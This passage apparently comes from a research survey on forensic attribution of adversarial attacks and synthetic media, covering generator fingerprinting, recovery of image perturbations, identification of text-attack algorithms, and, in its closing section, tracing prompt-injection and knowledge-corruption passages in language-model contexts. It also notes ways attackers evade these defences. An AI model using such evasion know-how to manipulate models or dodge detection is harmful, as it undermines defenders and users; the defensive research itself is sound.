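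Identifying the original model behind a fine-tuned copy would still be useful. *Fingerprints Run in the Family* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested how often this works. Its method, LineagePrint, takes several images from one source and computes a list of features for each. It keeps only the combinations of features that best separate known generators, averages them over the images, and subtracts the average for a pool of generated images processed the same way. The result is the source's fingerprint, which is matched to the nearest known fingerprint to identify the source or its family.

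With eight images per source, LineagePrint assigned lightly fine-tuned models and merged models to their base model in 551 of 576 cases. For models heavily fine-tuned towards a particular style, it did so in only 1 of 360. An attacker could therefore hide the base model by fine-tuning it heavily, perhaps without intending to.

These results fit Yu and colleagues' finding that fingerprints are tied to a model's weights. A light fine-tune keeps most of the base model's weights. Playground v2, which has SDXL's architecture but was trained from scratch, was as far from SDXL as from older Stable Diffusion models. The final decoder can also matter a great deal. Replacing Stable Diffusion 1.5's decoder with version 2.1's changed the attribution in all 24 cases. But images from SDXL, FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 were still attributed to their original family even after a pass through another family's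 autoencoder.

LineagePrint also has to recognise when a source is new. With 12 known models and 29 unseen ones, its AUROC was 0.89, meaning it rated a random set of images from an unseen model as less familiar than a random set from a known model 89% of the time. The best alternative reached 0.82 with the same averaging. Chen and colleagues can fix the false alarm rate in advance, at 5% for example, but only if they have images from known generators that went through the same compression and resizing as the evidence. Investigators often don't know how a file was processed before they received it.

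Once someone has identified a new generator, adding it to a system is fairly easy. The square-by-square classifier learned ten new generators by refitting its last layer. It named these correctly 85.1% of the time, while its accuracy on the original 17 fell from 95.8% to 93.3%. *Attribution as Retrieval* (2026) avoids retraining by storing example images in a database and looking for those most similar to the evidence. It needs only one or a few examples of a new generator. This resembles the searchable database that DARPA wanted, but the method was less accurate. In a nine-generator test, it was right only 54% of the time with ten examples, while the refitted classifier reached 72%.

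DARPA also wanted systems that group attacks without predefined families. *EchoTrace* (Giusti, Guarnera and Battiato, 2026) attempted this for synthetic faces. The method hides small parts of an image's compressed representation, predicts them from the surrounding parts, and keeps the prediction errors as the trace. It then looks for groups of images with similar traces, without labels or a fixed number of generators.

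In sets of 100 faces from ten generators, EchoTrace estimated an average of 9.4 sources in one collection and 9.7 in another. Its adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect grouping and about 0 for a random one, was 0.54 and 0.59, roughly twice that of the best earlier method without labels. It grouped most images with others from the same generator, but it combined the three versions of StyleGAN, a family of face generators, into one group.

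This method is still fragile. After three ordinary edits such as compression, resizing and blurring, the index fell to 0.08 on the first collection and 0.23 on the second. When a set contained pictures from only two generators, EchoTrace estimated about four. The method also needs all the pictures to show the same kind of thing. On a collection with a thousand kinds of objects, the index was 0.08 even without edits.

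### Video

The way a video changes from frame to frame offers evidence about its generator that a still image lacks. But video compression works across frames as well as within them and can obscure this evidence. In *SAGA*, Kundu, Mohanty and colleagues (2025) studied 19 generators and describe earlier work on attributing videos as limited to four.

SAGA first learns to separate real videos from synthetic ones, a task with plentiful labels. It then learns to identify generators using only 0.5% of the source-labeled data. In this stage, it compares each video with one from the same generator and one from a different generator, and adjusts its features to bring the matching pair closer together. Always choosing the most similar non-matching video available forces the network to learn the finest differences. Average accuracy was 95.0% with this choice and 70.3% with a common alternative that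 leaves out the hardest cases.

The system can also give less specific answers, such as the team that developed the generator or the version of Stable Diffusion it is based on. These answers help when two generators are too similar to tell apart. Knowing the team does not identify the person who made the video.

The 95.0% is a closed-set result from a network that trained on examples of each generator. *Retrieval-Driven Training-Free AI-Generated Video Attribution* (2026) describes a method that needs no such training. It compares a video's traces with those of stored examples. The closest match came from the right generator only 20.5% of the time, though this was still better than the existing methods tested on the same collection. The two studies used different data, so the gap can't be attributed to training alone, but a training-free method is closer to what an investigator would want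 for a newly released generator.

### Synthetic speech

Speech researchers use the term "source tracing" for identifying the system that generated a synthetic voice, and the Interspeech conference held a special session on it in 2025. Closed-set results are again excellent. *Anchoring the Unknown* (2026) reports 99.76% accuracy on MLAAD, a large collection of synthetic speech.

The speech method also did much better than the image classifier in open-set tests. With the threshold set to accept 95% of recordings from known systems, it mistook only 2.04% of recordings from unseen systems for known ones, compared with about 48% for the image classifier. This doesn't show that voices are easier to trace than pictures, because the image test included many close relatives of known generators. The speech study grouped architectures in a new way, which may have made its unseen systems less like the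 known ones. Open-set tests of speech have usually held out only a few systems, according to the study.

In speech research, *Understanding the strengths and weaknesses of SSL models* (2026) distinguishes checkpoint attribution, which identifies a particular set of trained weights, from implementation attribution, which identifies the code used to build the system. An investigator would usually want the checkpoint to link two recordings to one attacker, but needs the implementation to find out which public tool the attacker started from. Implementation attribution should give the same answer for copies of the tool that different people have trained. The paper's experiments used four speech systems retrained from scratch under controlled conditions to examine such differences. According to the paper, all earlier work found attribution harder as the models and their settings became more varied.

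*Forensic Similarity for Speech Deepfakes* (2025) argues that closed-set classifiers are unsuitable for real cases because they must be retrained whenever new systems appear. It favours source verification, which compares a recording with reference recordings to decide whether they share a source. The Johns Hopkins team had used the same idea for perturbation attacks, with equal error rates of 29% or more on unseen attacks. *Advancing Zero-Shot Open-Set Speech Deepfake Source Tracing* (2025) also borrows from speaker verification and tests its method on STOPA, a database that systematically varies the components of speech systems. It describes the lack of an agreed measure for open-set source tracing as a main obstacle, because without one it is hard to tell whether a method is better than another or was tested on an easier set of unknown systems.

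## Recovering the perturbation and the attacker's target, from 2022

An investigator who knows that an attacker used PGD still doesn't know what the attacker added to the image or which wrong label they wanted. Shortly before DARPA announced RED, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tried in *AdvMind* to infer the wanted label for black-box attacks still in progress.

### Reading the target from an attacker's queries

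A black-box attacker can estimate the gradient by trial and error. In each round, they send the model many slightly altered copies of their current image, see how the scores change, and move the image a small step in the direction that helps. The copies cluster around the current image, so the defender can estimate that image by averaging them and track the attacker's direction by comparing the averages between rounds. Because the defender owns the model, they can also compute the direction that would raise each label's score fastest. AdvMind compares the attacker's direction with these, converts the similarities into a probability that each label is the target, and multiplies each label's probabilities across rounds.

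An attacker can add fake queries to pull the average away from the real image, so AdvMind uses an average that limits the influence of outliers. It also alters the model's answers slightly, so that each label's score depends partly on its own set of pixels. With ten labels, for example, the third label's score might depend more on pixels 3, 13, 23 and so on. An attacker targeting that label will then tend to change those pixels.

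Pang and colleagues tested this with 100 queries per round, half of them fake. In most settings, the full method identified the target about 75% of the time by the third round. When the attacker made at least 60% of the queries fake, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to about 10%, roughly the same as guessing among the nine wrong labels. But the attack's success rate then fell to about zero, so hiding the target this way requires many more queries. An attacker can hide the target without those extra queries by spreading the attack over several accounts, because AdvMind assumes a single attacker. AdvMind also can't identify the target if the attacker computes δ on a substitute model, since there are then no queries to analyse.

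If a targeted attack succeeded, an investigator who has the finished adversarial example and the victim model can find the target without a query log by running the model on the image. The model will return the label the attacker chose. It is harder to find out how the model would have labelled the benign image and exactly what the attacker added.

### The problem for a single image

Gong, Yao and colleagues set out this problem formally in *Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations*. The investigator has the attacked image x' and the victim model, or a substitute if the victim is a black box. They want to recover δ, the label of the benign image, and the regions of the picture that the attack exploits. The proposed tool is a denoising network D, trained on pairs of attacked and benign images:

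estimate of x = D(x')

estimate of δ = x' − D(x')

REDRL and JPEG subtraction also estimate δ by subtracting a reconstruction, but only as a step towards naming the attack algorithm.

Any error in the reconstructed picture becomes an equal and opposite error in the estimate of δ. Suppose an attack raises a pixel from 100 to 108 and the denoiser returns 103. The restored pixel is off by 3%, too little to notice, but the estimated change is 5 instead of 8, an error of 38%.

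Gong and colleagues measure success in three ways. First, they calculate pixel error as the L2 distance between the reconstruction and the benign image. Second, they count how often the victim model gives both images the same label. Third, they add the estimated δ to the true benign image and count how often the model gives the result the same wrong label as x'. An investigator could not use the third measure because it requires the true benign image. Adding the estimated δ to the reconstruction instead would reproduce x', however bad the denoiser was.

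The last measure uses Grad-CAM, a method that maps which regions of a picture most support a given label. Gong and colleagues compare the maps for the true images with those for the estimates, and score their overlap using the same ratio as for manipulation localisation. In one example, an attack changed the victim model's label for a picture from "ptarmigan", a kind of grouse, to "shower curtain". An investigator with the victim model can draw the map for "shower curtain" from the attacked image. The denoiser adds an estimate of the map before the attack, which shows what evidence for "ptarmigan" the attack suppressed.

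### A denoiser that preserves decisions

A denoiser trained only to restore pixels removes much of the perturbation, but the remainder is often enough to mislead the model. Gong and colleagues therefore built CDD-RED (class-discriminative denoising for RED), which adds a second loss. This loss encourages a denoiser whose reconstruction gets the same output from a fixed classifier, VGG19, as the benign image does. It also encourages the benign image plus the estimated δ to get the same output as the attacked image.

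They also varied the training images by cropping and padding them, and with CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one picture into another. These operations move or remove pixels without changing the remaining values of δ, whereas blurring would damage the pattern the network has to learn. For the decision loss, they used only altered images that VGG19 still gave the same label.

The training data came from FGSM, PGD and CW attacks on five ImageNet classifiers. The comparison includes Denoised Smoothing, an earlier defence whose denoiser also learns to preserve decisions, but only on benign images.

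| Measure | Plain denoising | Denoised Smoothing | CDD-RED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel error (lower is better) | 9.32 | 19.19 | 13.04 |
| Benign label restored | 42.8% | 86.6% | 85.7% |
| Wrong label reproduced | 72.0% | 72.5% | 80.4% |

Plain denoising has the lowest pixel error but restores the benign label only half as often as Denoised Smoothing and CDD-RED. The decision loss accounts for most of the difference. When Gong and colleagues removed it but kept the altered training images, CDD-RED restored only 47.6% of the labels. CDD-RED restores the label no more often than Denoised Smoothing, so its advantage is a better estimate of δ.

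That estimate is still rough. In a separate test on PGD attacks, the true perturbations had an average L2 length of 20.60, and CDD-RED's error was 11.73, or 57% of that length. On CIFAR-10 images, which the denoiser had not trained on, the error was 1.52. A perturbation limited to 8 pixel levels has a length of at most 1.74 on these images (8/255 times the square root of 3,072, the number of values in each image), so the estimate was at best slightly closer to the truth than assuming no perturbation. Yet it reproduced the wrong label in 99.6% of cases. Plain denoising had a smaller error, 0.94, but restored the benign label in only 9.9% of cases.

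CDD-RED seems to recover the part of the perturbation that affects a classifier's output but to get many individual pixel values wrong. This may be enough for someone who wants to know what the attack did to the model. The method is less suitable for finding signatures such as FGSM's equal-sized changes, because the decision loss does not reward the network for preserving them.

CDD-RED's estimated perturbations also work as attacks. Those recovered from PGD attacks on ResNet50 fooled four other networks 77.5% to 90% of the time.

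### Attacks outside the training data

Gong and colleagues also tested CDD-RED on attacks it had not seen. These included AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks with improved versions of PGD, and feature attacks, which make the network's internal response to one image resemble its response to another. They also included Wasserstein attacks, which shift brightness between nearby pixels under a limit that depends on how much brightness moves and how far, and attacks on smoothed classifiers, which take a majority vote over many noisy copies of the input.

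| Attack | Pixel error | Benign label restored | Wrong label reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, PGD and CW (known) | 13.04 | 85.7% | 80.4% |
| AutoAttack | 8.81 | 94.6% | 88.4% |
| Feature attack | 7.99 | 93.3% | 63.5% |
| Wasserstein attack | 11.66 | 97.5% | 37.5% |
| PGD on a smoothed classifier | 15.89 | 76.1% | 61.5% |
| Adaptive PGD | 12.24 | 36.3% | 57.1% |

CDD-RED restored the benign label more often for three of the unseen attacks than for the known ones, probably because these attacks were easier to undo. Plain denoising also restored 84.7% of the labels after AutoAttack and 92.5% after the Wasserstein attack, compared with 42.8% for the known attacks. Recovering the wrong label is a better test of whether the method recovers an unfamiliar δ, and CDD-RED did much worse on this test for feature and Wasserstein attacks. Gong and colleagues attribute the Wasserstein result to training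 only on L2 and L∞ attacks.

In the adaptive test, the attacker knows the denoiser and runs PGD through it, with a limit of 20 pixel levels, so that the attack still works after denoising. CDD-RED then restored only 36.3% of the benign labels, though this was still more than plain denoising (33.2%) and Denoised Smoothing (27.3%). The test used a single attack with one setting, so a stronger attack could probably lower the figure.

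Feeding unattacked images into CDD-RED does little harm. On a mixture of attacked images, benign images and images with random noise, denoising with CDD-RED raised the classifier's accuracy from 63.1% to 89.1%.

Gong and colleagues sketch how the denoiser could link a new attack to a library of known ones. They treat the reconstruction as the benign image, run every known attack on it, estimate each resulting perturbation with the same denoiser, and choose the attack whose estimate is most similar to that of the new attack. In their example, the closest match to a PGD attack on AlexNet was PGD on VGG19, the victim model in the library most similar to AlexNet. This is close to the searchable catalogue that DARPA wanted, and it needs only one example of the new attack. But one successful match is weak evidence, and the procedure always returns some match, even for a new algorithm. Later work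 uses perturbation estimates to infer the victim model.

### Separate dictionaries for the picture and the attack

CDD-RED does not guarantee that a particular answer is right. The equation x' = x + δ has infinitely many solutions, since any picture can serve as x if δ makes up the difference. In *Reverse Engineering ℓp attacks*, Thaker, Giampouras and Vidal (2022) asked under what conditions one can identify the correct solution. Vidal was also part of DARPA's team at Johns Hopkins.

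The method uses two dictionaries, which are large tables of examples. The columns of the signal dictionary Ds are benign training images, grouped into one block per class. The columns of the attack dictionary Da are perturbations computed on those images, with one block for each combination of class and type of limit (L1, L2 or L∞). An attacked image should then be a weighted mix of columns from just two blocks, one with images of the right class and one with attacks of the right type on that class.

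To find them, the method chooses weights cs and ca that

minimise Σ‖cs[i]‖₂ + Σ‖ca[i][j]‖₂, subject to x' = Ds·cs + Da·ca

Here i runs over the classes and j over the types of limit, and each term is the L2 length of the weights in one block. Keeping the sum small favours solutions with few active blocks. For example, weights of 3 and 4 contribute √(9 + 16) = 5 if they are in the same block, but 3 + 4 = 7 if they are in different blocks. The active blocks give the class and the type of limit, Ds·cs estimates the benign image, and Da·ca estimates δ. The method identifies the type of limit but not the algorithm, so it does not distinguish between FGSM and PGD under an L∞ limit.

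Real images never match a mix of examples exactly, so Thaker and colleagues allow a small mismatch. They add blocks gradually, starting with those that best explain the part of the image not yet accounted for.

### What the guarantee requires

Their main theorem says that the minimisation finds the correct class and type of limit whenever

γ < θ

Roughly, the angle γ measures how far a direction in the space spanned by the two correct blocks can be from the examples in those blocks, and the angle θ measures how close the examples in all other blocks come to that space. So the examples in the correct blocks must cover their own space well, and the other examples must lie far from it. A second theorem shows that it is enough to check a much smaller set of points in the space. If the correct picture block and attack block also have no direction in common, they determine x and δ exactly.

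The guarantee depends on assumptions about both images and networks. Benign images of one class must be mixes of a modest number of examples. Earlier research had shown that photographs of one face under different lighting come close to this, which is why Thaker and colleagues tested their method on faces. Each image of a handwritten digit may resemble a mix of its nearest neighbours, though the images as a whole do not form such a simple space. Photographs of dogs in arbitrary poses fit the assumption much less well. The dictionaries also grow quickly. With the experiments' 200 examples per block, ImageNet's 1,000 classes would need 800,000 columns.

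The attack on a new image must also be a mix of attacks on training images. Thaker and colleagues argue that this holds for ReLU networks, whose units pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network is linear within each of many small regions of its input space. Within a region, all loss gradients are mixes of the same few patterns, so the gradient for a new image may be a mix of the gradients for training images if the region contains enough of them.

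This argument suits L2 attacks best, because an L2 step is proportional to the gradient. FGSM keeps only the gradient's signs, and the signs of a mix of gradients can't always be written as a mix of each gradient's signs. For example, the gradients (3, −1, −1) and (−1, 3, −1) add up to (2, 2, −2), which has the signs (1, 1, −1). No mix of (1, −1, −1) and (−1, 1, −1) can produce that, because the first two entries of any such mix add up to zero. PGD adds another difficulty because its path may cross several regions.

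Different attack types can also produce perturbations that point in similar directions. In the earlier three-number example, the perturbations from FGSM and the L2 step are only 36 degrees apart because both come from the same gradient. Thaker and colleagues did not calculate γ and θ for their data, but their results provide an indirect check.

| Data and attack | Correct label, network alone | Correct label, block-sparse method | Correct type of limit |
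|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, L∞ | 15.1% | 97% | 52% |
| Faces, L2 | 4.2% | 96% | 76% |
| Faces, L1 | 53.7% | 96% | 39% |
| Digits, L∞ | 0.03% | 77.3% | 73.2% |
| Digits, L2 | 44.1% | 85.3% | 46% |
| Digits, L1 | 42.0% | 86.0% | 36.6% |

All the attacks were versions of PGD, and guessing the type of limit at random would be right 33% of the time. If the assumptions held and the solver were exact, every entry in the last column would be 100%. The averages are 56% for faces and 52% for digits, so either the assumptions or the approximate solver must fail for many of these images. On faces, the method recognises L2 attacks better than L∞ attacks, which fits the argument about signs. On digits, it recognises L∞ attacks better, perhaps because the L∞ limit there was 30% of the full pixel range, which leaves a very strong trace.

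Recovering the label worked much better. Average accuracy on attacked faces was 96.3%, the same as the undefended network's accuracy on unattacked ones. On digits, it was 82.8%, compared with 73.6% for the best adversarially trained network. Explicitly modelling the attack helped, since a similar method without an attack dictionary reached only 70.3% on faces and 68.3% on digits.

Thaker and colleagues also tested three unseen attack algorithms, including CW, on the digits. The method identified the type of limit correctly in 65.7% of cases, a higher rate than for the known attacks, though none of the unseen attacks used the difficult L1 limit. This suggests that the PGD examples in the dictionary can represent attacks made by other algorithms with the same limit.

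### Generative models of the benign image

*A Linearly Convergent GAN Inversion-based Algorithm for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions* (2023) replaces the dictionary of benign images with a generative model, a GAN. Its algorithm searches for an input to the generator and a mix of known attacks that together reproduce the attacked image. The result depends on whether the GAN can generate the benign image, which is easier for faces or digits than for photographs of arbitrary things.

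Diffusion models can represent more varied pictures, and researchers have used them widely to clean attacked images before classification, a defence called purification. It has two stages. The defender first adds random noise to the attacked image, which *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) writes as

noisy image = √σ · x' + √(1 − σ) · noise

The diffusion model then removes the noise. If σ is 0.9 and pixel values run from −1 to 1, a perturbation of 8 levels shrinks to about 0.06. The noise has a typical size of 0.32, so it swamps the perturbation. Adding more noise removes more of the attack but also more of the picture. *NADD* (2026) describes this trade-off as a limit on how well purification resists stronger attacks.

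Subtracting the purified image from x' would probably give a poor estimate of δ. Noise that hides the perturbation also hides equally faint details in the picture, and the diffusion model has to generate replacements for them. The difference would therefore mix δ with the generated details.

Purification is less reliable than it first seemed, even for recovering the label. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a re-evaluation that disputed the original results and put robustness at 45.83%.

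### Attacking the image again

Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026), in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, restore the original label without reconstructing the image. An attacker who keeps δ small usually stops just after the image crosses into the wrong class. A second attack that pushes the image away from its current label should therefore move it back into the original class. The defender continues this second attack until the label changes, and does not need to know the true label or train anything.

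The method restored at least 91% of labels for seven untargeted attack algorithms on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and at least 97.9% for five algorithms on recordings of ten spoken commands. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 when the second attack is DeepFool. The last column compares the direction of the second attack with the reverse of δ, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

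| Original attack | Label restored | Length of δ | Length of second attack | Match with reversed δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.1% | 1.139 | 0.0032 | 0.367 |
| DeepFool | 99.9% | 0.196 | 0.0030 | 0.778 |
| CW | 99.8% | 0.157 | 0.0003 | 0.978 |
| LocalSearch | 91.3% | 5.756 | 0.0194 | 0.008 |

LocalSearch is a black-box attack that changes a few pixels at a time. A second attack undoes it well despite moving almost at a right angle to the first, so restoring the label gives little information about the perturbation δ. With CW, by contrast, the second attack recovers the direction of δ almost exactly, because CW looks for the shortest path across the boundary and DeepFool takes the shortest path back. The second attack does not recover the length of δ, because it stops as soon as the label changes, after about 0.2% of the distance back to the benign image.

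Gong and colleagues had tried a similar approach as a baseline for CDD-RED. They used PGD to push attacked images back to their true class, which they assumed was known. This restored the benign label in 83% to 99.8% of cases. But the estimated perturbations reproduced the wrong label in only 5% to 7% of cases, and the restored images were further from the benign images than the attacked ones had been.

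Targeted attacks are harder to undo because they may move the image further from its original class. Morimoto and colleagues aimed attacks at the label that the model had ranked second, third, fourth or fifth for the benign image. For the fifth-ranked label, their method restored 81% to 95% of images attacked with CW, but only 12% to 17% of those attacked with FGSM. On CIFAR-10, guessing among the other nine labels would give about 12%. The second attack, which is meant to undo the first, sometimes moves the image into a third class between the other two, or in the wrong direction. The study did not test targets ranked below fifth, though an attacker on ImageNet could choose from hundreds of them.

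The method also needs a detector, because it changes the label of every image it receives. Morimoto and colleagues combined it with one that flags images whose labels are unusually easy to change. One version of this combination correctly labelled about 90% of attacked CIFAR-10 images and 85.7% of benign ones. If one image in a thousand were an attack, the system would mislabel about 160 benign images for each attack it corrected.

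The study did not include an attacker who knows about the second attack. Such an attacker could move the image well past the boundary instead of stopping just beyond it, for example by raising CW's confidence setting. This would require a larger perturbation, but it would remove the closeness to the boundary that the method depends on.

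## Identifying attacks on text and language models, from 2022

An attacker alters a picture or a recording by adding a small δ to its numerical values, but text has no equivalent. The smallest possible change to a sentence is to replace, insert or delete one character, and a reader can see it. Inserting a letter also shifts every later character by one place, so subtracting the original from the altered text position by position would produce nonsense.

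Attack algorithms for text search for words to replace, instead of adding noise as image attacks do. A typical one ranks the words by how much each affects the victim model's answer, then tries replacements for the most important words until the label changes. To keep the change small, it may limit the share of words it alters or require the new sentence to have a similar meaning, as measured by another network. Xie, Brophy and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, point out that attacks on short texts are much harder to attribute because they may change only a single word, whereas an attack on a photograph can change every pixel.

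### One sentence, two attacks

Asthana and colleagues include a table of several altered versions of a sentence from a film review. In the original, the film "winds up accomplishing neither in full" and leaves its viewers "dissatisfied". XLNet, one of the three models they attacked, classified this as negative with 89.2% confidence. Both attacks in the table changed its answer to positive.

| Attack algorithm | "winds" | "neither" | "dissatisfied" | Confidence in "positive" |
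|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug (misspellings) | wirnds | enither | dissatAsfied | 60.1% |
| TextFooler (synonyms) | gusty | neither | incensed | 74.1% |

The misspelling attack leaves these clues:

- Three strings are not English words, and each is one edit away from a word that fits.
- The edits are of three types: an inserted letter, a swap of two neighbours and a substitution.
- One word has a capital in the middle, which ordinary typing rarely produces.

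The synonym attack leaves different ones:

- Every word is spelled correctly and the capitals are normal, so a spell checker would find nothing.
- "Gusty up" is ungrammatical, and a language model would rate it as very improbable.
- "Gusty" is related to winds in the weather, not to the verb in "winds up". This suggests that the algorithm looked for replacements word by word, without using the context.

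An investigator could restore the misspelled sentence with some confidence. The synonyms are harder to undo, because "incensed" could have replaced "angry" or "annoyed" just as well as "dissatisfied".

Some attacks leave no clue in the text. An algorithm called BAE changed only "dissatisfied" to "satisfied" in the same sentence. The result reads naturally, and since it now praises the film, XLNet's new answer is arguably correct.

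### Evidence from the text, a language model and the victim

Xie and colleagues, the group behind the TCAB collection of attacks, trained classifiers to decide whether a text had been attacked and by which algorithm. They started from a standard numerical representation of the text by BERT, a language model, and added three groups of features:

- **Text.** These are surface properties such as the number of characters outside the basic English set, words with mixed capitals, punctuation marks and average word length.
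- **Language model.** One model estimates how probable each word is in its context, and another measures how predictable the text is overall.
- **Victim classifier.** These features describe what happens inside a classifier when it reads the text: its output, the activity of its internal units, and its gradients.

Texts differ in length, so Xie and colleagues summarised the word-by-word measurements with averages, variances and quantiles, both for the whole text and for its beginning, middle and end. They always took the victim features from RoBERTa, even when the attack had targeted BERT or XLNet.

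The table gives accuracy for their better type of classifier, averaged over six data sets and three victim models. Guessing would score 50% in the first column of results and about 8% in the second, where the options are eleven attacks and unaltered text.

| Features | Attacked or unaltered | Which attack |
|---|---|---|
| BERT representation only | 74% | 30% |
| With text features | 81% | 51% |
| With language-model features as well | 84% | 53% |
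| With victim features as well | 89% | 57% |

Simple surface features were the most useful for identifying the algorithm. The victim features added less, but a company whose own classifier is under attack can easily obtain them.

Accuracy varied greatly between algorithms. The figures below are approximate because they come from rounded entries in Xie and colleagues' published table of predictions.

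| Attack | Toolkit | Changes | Correctly identified | Most common wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIPER | OpenAttack | Characters | Almost 100% | None |
| TextBugger | Both | Characters and words | 73% | TextFooler (6%) |
| HotFlip | OpenAttack | Characters and words | 69% | Genetic (21%) |
| Genetic | OpenAttack | Words | 63% | HotFlip (18%) |
| DeepWordBug | TextAttack | Characters | 61% | Pruthi (11%) |
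| BAE | TextAttack | Words | 53% | TextFooler (15%) |
| TextFooler | TextAttack | Words | 48% | Unaltered (14%) |
| Pruthi | TextAttack | Characters | 36% | Unaltered or DeepWordBug (11% each) |
| PSO | TextAttack | Words | 36% | IGA (13%) |
| IGA | TextAttack | Words | 35% | PSO (13%) |
| FasterGenetic | TextAttack | Words | 28% | TextFooler (25%) |

VIPER is unmistakable because it replaces letters with similar-looking ones that carry accents or other marks. FasterGenetic and TextFooler both choose replacement words whose embeddings (numerical representations of meaning) are close to the original word's, which is probably why the classifier confused the two attacks.

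The top four algorithms are the four that Xie and colleagues ran with OpenAttack. Attacks from that toolkit change more words, which makes them easier to recognise, but the software may also leave its own trace. In one published example, the original comment begins with the odd spelling "YOu". Both OpenAttack versions correct the capital and one puts a space before a comma, while three of the four TextAttack versions keep "YOu" or drop only its middle letter. If the classifier uses such details, it is partly identifying the toolkit. That would explain why it confuses Genetic with HotFlip, although Genetic tests combinations of replacements and HotFlip uses the victim model's gradient. The trace is useful evidence for RED, but it would disappear if an attacker rewrote the algorithm or tidied the text afterwards.

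Xie and colleagues expect real cases to be easier in one respect, since an abusive account usually posts more than one message. Their results support this. Of ten messages altered with FasterGenetic, on average about three would be labeled "FasterGenetic" and two or three "TextFooler". Of ten altered with TextFooler, about five would be labeled "TextFooler" and fewer than one "FasterGenetic". The mixture of labels would help tell the two attacks apart, provided that the errors on different messages are fairly independent. If many accounts show the same mixture, one group may be running them.

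### New victims, new attacks and new subjects

Xie and colleagues also trained the classifier on attacks against two of the victim models and tested it on attacks against the third. It still identified the attack algorithm 57% of the time, almost the same as before. The comparable test on speech had failed badly, but it changed several things at once, while this one changed only the victim. All three victims are also networks of the same general type, trained for the same tasks.

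For unknown attacks, Xie and colleagues tested only detection. They left Pruthi, FasterGenetic or VIPER out of the training data and tested whether the detector could still separate the missing attack from unaltered text. Average accuracy was 86%, but it fell to 66% for VIPER on one set of news comments. The other classifier had identified VIPER almost perfectly after training on it, so strange characters are apparently easy for a classifier to detect only after it has been trained on them. They did not test whether a classifier could recognise that an attack was new, which the Johns Hopkins team had tried to do for speech.

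Another approach is to describe an unfamiliar attack rather than name it. In *What Models Know About Their Attackers*, Xie, Brophy and colleagues (2021) tried to infer three properties of an attack from the altered text. Their classifiers were 74% accurate on whether the attacker had access to the victim model, 75% on whether the attack changed words or characters, and 78% on whether the attacker tried to keep the language coherent. Guessing would be 50% accurate on each.

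These figures don't show that the properties themselves leave a trace. Only two of the eleven algorithms, HotFlip and TextBugger, counted as having access to the model, so a classifier could detect access by recognising those two. Testing on algorithms missing from the training data would have shown whether it did. Classifiers trained on one data set and tested on another scored only 54% to 63%, so they also depended heavily on the subject and style of the texts.

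The same study tried to locate the altered words, the text equivalent of finding the edited part of a picture. Its better method reached an F1 score of 0.74, compared with 0.53 for random marking. It tended to mark whole stretches of text around an altered word, and it did poorly on tweets full of user names and links, which look strange even when unaltered.

### What the TCAB benchmark adds

TCAB contains 909,987 unaltered texts alongside its 1.5 million attacks. The texts are tweets about climate change, two sets of film reviews, and three sets of comments or tweets that may be abusive. Asthana and colleagues attacked only texts the victim model had classified correctly. In the abuse data they attacked only the abusive texts, because an attacker has more reason to hide abuse than to make a harmless comment look abusive. They put all versions of a source text in the same split of the data,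 so a classifier couldn't score well by remembering sentences from training.

To check whether the attacks had changed the meaning, five paid workers rated each of 5,581 altered texts on a five-point scale. The original label counted as preserved if the median rating still agreed with it. The attacks preserved the label in 67.6% of cases overall, with about 81% for abusive texts and 48% to 52% for the three sentiment data sets. A neutral rating of a positive or negative review counted as a change, so some of these texts had become unclear rather than reversed in sentiment. BAE did worst on the shorter film reviews, where it preserved 31% of the labels.

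So in about half of the sentiment examples, the victim's new answer may be reasonable. These examples still test whether a classifier can recognise the tool that altered a text, but accuracy on them may not carry over to a more careful attacker, who would discard versions that lost the intended meaning. Asthana and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say having people check every example would be much more expensive.

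Their baseline classifier detected attacks with 91.7% accuracy and identified the algorithm 66.7% of the time. The identification rate is about ten points higher than in the earlier study, mainly because they trained BERT for the task instead of using its standard representation. BERT trained this way, with no other features, reached about 60%, so it had learned from examples most of what Xie and colleagues had measured by hand. Accuracy was lowest on Wikipedia comments, at 49% to 57% depending on the victim model.

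### Injected passages in a long context

Attacks on large language models often have no original text to recover. These models read instructions and documents as one continuous text, called the context. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing an instruction in a document. In knowledge corruption, the attacker plants false statements in a database from which the system retrieves passages before answering. The attacker writes the whole passage in both cases, so the investigator must determine separately which passage caused the harmful output and which tool wrote it.

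Research on the first question, known as context traceback, has advanced further. It starts from an output already known to be wrong or harmful. One test removes one passage at a time and measures how far the probability of that output falls. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) explains that this fails when several passages contain the same instruction. If five do, removing one leaves four, and the probability hardly changes. Another test gives the model each passage alone, but it fails when the output depends on two passages together. For example, "Alice is taller than Bob" and "Bob is taller than Charlie" together imply that Alice is taller than Charlie, but neither does alone.

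Shapley values, a method from game theory, deal with both cases by adding passages in many random orders and averaging how much each one raises the probability. A long context requires far too many runs of the model. TracLLM reduces the work by searching in groups. With 200 passages and five to find, it divides the context into eight groups of 25. It scores the groups, keeps the five highest-scoring, splits each in half, and repeats until every group is a single passage. This takes about six rounds of at most ten groups. When it averages a group's contributions, it uses only the largest fifth or so, because a passage that depends on another contributes nothing when it is added before the other.

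Wang and colleagues proved that this search with Shapley values finds the responsible passages when the output requires all of them or when any one of them is enough. In both cases, the investigator must ask for at least as many passages as are responsible. The proof does not cover mixed cases, such as an output that requires either one passage or two others together.

### AttnTrace, step by step

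Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *AttnTrace*, avoid most of these repeated tests by looking inside the model. Language models use a mechanism called attention: for each word they produce, they assign a weight to every earlier piece of text, or token, according to how much it should influence the result. AttnTrace uses these weights as follows:

1. It takes a random 40% of the passages and gives them to the model together with the user's instruction and the harmful output.
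2. For each token in those passages, it averages the attention weight from all the tokens of the output, across every part of the model that computes attention.
3. It scores each passage by the average of its five highest tokens. Most of the useful weight falls on a few tokens, often full stops, and including the rest would add noise.
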